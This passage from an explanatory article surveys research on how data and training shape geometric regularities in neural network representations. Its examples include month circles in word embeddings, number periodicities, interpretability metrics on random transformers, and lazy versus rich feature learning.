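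Representations of the months can form a circle even when months occur near one another only by chance. Karkada and colleagues simulated this by setting M* to zero for every pair of months. With 25,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order, and their dot products nearly reproduced the deleted values.

The explanation is that the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Suppose that word i has its own season t_i, and that its frequency at time t is

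P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is largest at zero. If words otherwise occur independently, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

for some function K. All seasonal words therefore belong to one large matrix with the same symmetry as the months. As with the deleted word pairs in analogies, the deletion is too small to disturb the leading patterns. It changes only 144 entries, none larger than 2 in size, so it can't shift any eigenvalue by more than 24, while the leading ones grow with the number of seasonal words.

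Karkada and colleagues tested this by factorizing a tiny matrix with only the months and ten strongly seasonal words. The circle reappeared, but not when they used the number words from "one" to "seventeen" instead.

These experiments edited a table of counts, and nobody has yet retrained a language model on text without the month pairs. The result also depends on compression. If M* had no negative eigenvalues, embeddings with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the edited table exactly, including the zeros, and the circle would disappear. The text repeats the seasonal pattern many times, but the pattern reappears in the month embeddings only because they have too few dimensions to store the exceptions.

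### Chords and stars

In October 2026, Storan and colleagues extended the theory from cycles to any symmetry group, a set of operations that leave the co-occurrence matrix unchanged. For the months, the operations are shifts along the calendar. The embeddings must be built from the group's own basic patterns, called irreducible representations. These are sines and cosines for shifts around a cycle, and spherical harmonics (the equivalent of waves on a sphere's surface) for rotations of a sphere.

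Their first new case was the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. They assumed that chord co-occurrence doesn't change when all chords move up or down by the same amount, or when an inversion exchanges major and minor. A matrix with this symmetry has 19 free constants instead of 300, and it accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the measured co-occurrence matrix. The theory then predicts the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of related keys. The chord embeddings matched this prediction with an average cosine similarity of 0.98.

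The other case was a map of the sky. Earlier work had found that language models arrange 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. In Mistral Large 2, the arrangement matched the true positions with a cosine similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled names. Storan and colleagues also predicted finer waves on the sphere and found them in the expected order in five of seven models.

The link to text is weaker here. Word embeddings from four stargazing guides reached only 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled names. Storan and colleagues chose these guides from 24 astronomy books because their co-occurrences correlated with the true angles, so some agreement was likely. Simulations suggest that embeddings from 32 to 64 times as much text would match the language model, which may well have been trained on that much text about stars. The theory also applies only to words with a symmetry,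 and Storan and colleagues acknowledge that many families of words have none.

### Changing one thing at a time

Numbers offer a better-controlled test. In many models, the vectors for the numbers from 0 to 999 contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and changed the text, the architecture or the optimizer. They then tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its vector, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect).

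| Change | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None (transformer with the Muon optimizer) | 85.4 |
| A different optimizer, AdamW | 72.1 |
| At most one number in each training sequence | 45.0 |
| Numbers moved into unrelated texts | 28.8 |
| Every number replaced by a random one, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |
| An LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, with AdamW | about 0 |

The waves remained after all of these changes. They even appear in simple counts of how often each number occurs in the text, without any model, presumably because people write round numbers more often. By contrast, a probe can recover a number's last digit only with the right text and the right architecture. The probe began to work on the LSTM when Fu and colleagues added residual connections, which carry each layer's input past it unchanged.

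A network's number vectors can have a strong wave of period 10 without revealing the last digit, because the wave only shows that the average vectors for the ten digits differ. Suppose a network stores each number as its last digit plus B times the remaining digits. With B = 0.001, every number ending in 7 lies between 7 and 7.1, and a probe can easily pick them out. With B = 5, the numbers 17 and 22 are both stored as 12. The averages for the digits are just as far apart as before, but numbers with different last digits now overlap. So when two models share a wave, they may have inherited it from the same word frequencies, and it is weak evidence of what either can compute.

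Fu and colleagues also trained transformers only on addition. When the numbers spanned several tokens, the last digit could be read from the representation with either optimizer, because each output token is a sum with the thousands carried over to the next token. When every number was a single token, the representation depended on the optimizer and the random seed. Training in base 15 produced periods of 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. In these experiments, the structure comes from the task rather than from word frequencies.

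### Networks that nobody has trained

Sparse autoencoders seem to find meaningful features in language models. A common way to check is to have a language model describe what one of the autoencoder's latents responds to, then test whether the description correctly identifies the tokens that activate it. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this test to Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and to copies with random parameters. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained models.

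Heap and colleagues found one way to bring the score down to chance, which was to give each token a new random vector every time it occurred. A random network with consistent token vectors passes the test because the text already has structure. Suppose the input is a sum of a few features, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by any matrix W gives (WD)z, a sum of the same features in new directions. Real layers are nonlinear, but in simulations a small random network with a ReLU also kept its outputs sparse, and sometimes made them sparser than its inputs. Heap and colleagues don't know whether preserving or adding sparsity matters more.

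This result undermines high average scores as evidence that a network has learned the features. It also weakens the evidence from sparsity, since a sum of a few directions can pass through a network without any learning. But it doesn't show that the two kinds of network have the same features. In the random copies, latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. Heap and colleagues say that sparse autoencoders may still capture learned features that their scores fail to distinguish.

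The power laws in latent frequencies need the same control. If the latents of a random network mostly activate on single tokens, their frequencies should roughly follow the tokens' Zipf curve. A similar curve in a trained model would then be poor evidence about what the model has learned.

### What gradient descent adds

The explanations of word-vector arithmetic require certain ratios of word frequencies to match. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue that the way gradient descent minimizes the loss can turn concepts into directions even when the ratios don't match.

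In a language model's final layer, the ratio P(king)/P(queen) is e^(−h·v), where h is the context vector and v is the output vector of "queen" minus that of "king". Let h be (1, 0) in contexts that are clearly about a woman and (−1, 0) in contexts that are clearly about a man. The ratio should be zero in the first case and infinite in the second, so v has to keep growing. A simplified loss for this is

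e^(−v₁) + e^(−v₁) = 2e^(−v₁)

where v₁ is the first entry of v. If v₁ starts at 0, gradient descent raises it to log(1 + 2t) after time t and leaves the second entry alone. The same happens to the difference between "woman" and "man". Suppose the two differences start out exactly opposite, at (0, 1) and (0, −1):

| Time | First entry of both | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.80 |
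| 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.98 |

The random starting values persist but become negligible. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine similarity approaches 1 in general when the context vectors are fixed. When the context vectors also change during training, their proof assumes that all the relevant vectors start out perpendicular and equally long.

They also simulated text with random dependencies among three to seven yes-or-no concepts. The average cosine similarity between word differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. The evidence from LLaMA-2 is weaker. The average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same passages lined up better with the French–Spanish direction for single words than with the directions for most other concepts, but the similarity was much lower than in the simulations.

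Jiang and colleagues' theorems cover one simplified part of next-word prediction. They rely on contexts that almost completely rule out one of two words, and the theory assumes that every combination of concepts has its own word. The theorems give a reason why gradient descent turns a distinction into a direction, but the distinction has to be in the text already.

### How often a fact must appear

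Language models represent only some relations linearly. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, 2025) compared how linearly a model represents a relation with how often the related words occur together in the training text. They counted a relation as linear if a single map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, could turn the representation of the subject, such as Miles Davis, into the model's representation of the answer, such as trumpet. This is looser than requiring a constant offset. They scored each relation by how often editing the subject's representation with this map changed the answer as intended, for example from trumpet to guitar.

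Average scores were above 90 percent once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times in the training of OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The OLMo thresholds held whether the models had been trained on 41 billion tokens or 2 trillion, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the stage of training. OLMo-7B needed about a quarter as many examples as OLMo-1B, which suggests that model size also matters, although three models are too few to be sure.

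The correlation between a relation's frequency and its score was 0.82, but nobody changed the frequency and retrained the model to test whether it was the cause. Common relations may also be simpler, which could explain the correlation. A model can also know a fact without representing it linearly. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but the linear map worked for only 44 percent. On average, a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times in the training data.

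Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse inference, fitting a statistical model on OLMo that estimates how common a word is from how linear its relations are. They then applied it to GPT-J, which had trained on different text. For the answers to the relations, the estimate was within a factor of ten of the true count 65 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for always guessing the average. The estimates are rough, but the method carries over to a new model and dataset. They had little success predicting how often pairs of words occur together.

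### Training without learning features

A network can train successfully while its representations stay almost unchanged. The earlier two-layer network, which computes wux and learns to output 2x, is an example. If both parameters start at 0.01, the representation ux becomes 141 times larger during training. If u starts at 10 and w at 0, the network learns the same function by raising w to 0.2, and its representation changes by only 0.02 percent.

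Theorists call training lazy when the network's features barely change and rich when the network learns new features from the data. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the scale of the starting weights, the learning rate and the width together determine whether an infinitely wide network trains in the lazy or the rich way. In the lazy limit, the network behaves like a classical statistical model with fixed features.

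*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2020) provides a clean test of whether data alone can produce regularities, by calculating what word2vec learns in two infinite-width limits. The embeddings of US cities and states stayed essentially random in the lazy limit, where the features are fixed, but cities separated from states in the limit where training can change the features. Both cases used the same text, so its statistics don't shape a representation unless training can change the features.

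Experiments on small networks are consistent with this. In *Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (2025), rich networks learned low-dimensional representations and handled a region of inputs left out of training, while lazy networks kept random, nearly perpendicular representations and failed on that region. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) found that lazy networks could not form a general representation of whether two inputs are the same. Rich training can take different forms, though, because the objective, architecture and starting weights can each change the features in different ways (*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, 2025).

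### One dataset, several geometries

Even networks that learn features can represent the same data in different shapes. Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model of superposition on 12 features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle. With six to ten, it put them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference. With twelve, it made them all perpendicular. A network without the ReLU kept the circular structure at six to ten dimensions. The cycle in the data made a circle possible, but whether one formed depended on the width and the ReLU.

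The same shape can also have different origins. Karkada and colleagues found that word embeddings contain a rough map of the US states, because nearby states occur together more often. Prieto and colleagues found a map in a small network trained to give the direction from one US city to another. The training data covered 1,000 cities and included each pair only once, so no two cities occurred together more often than others. A linear probe could still read the coordinates of held-out cities from the embeddings, with an R² of 0.98. When the researchers kept only the part of the embeddings that encodes the coordinates, the network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. When they removed that part, accuracy fell to 22 percent.

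Although the second map didn't come from co-occurrence, it came from data, because the correct answers depend on where the cities are. "The data" therefore includes both which inputs occur together and which outputs are correct.

Most of these regularities depend on both the data and learning. For word embeddings, the role of each is fairly clear. The text determines the eigenvectors, the objective determines which matrix they come from and so how much weight each one gets, and the width determines how many the network keeps. No one has such a complete account for language models. One informative experiment would be to train several of them on text in which the whole seasonal pattern is scrambled, including words such as "ski" and "beach", while the months keep their grammar and frequency. If co-occurrence is the source of the months' circular arrangement, the circle should disappear in every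 architecture. If it survived, the models would have to be learning the order of the months from something else, such as sentences that explain the calendar or tasks that require counting months.
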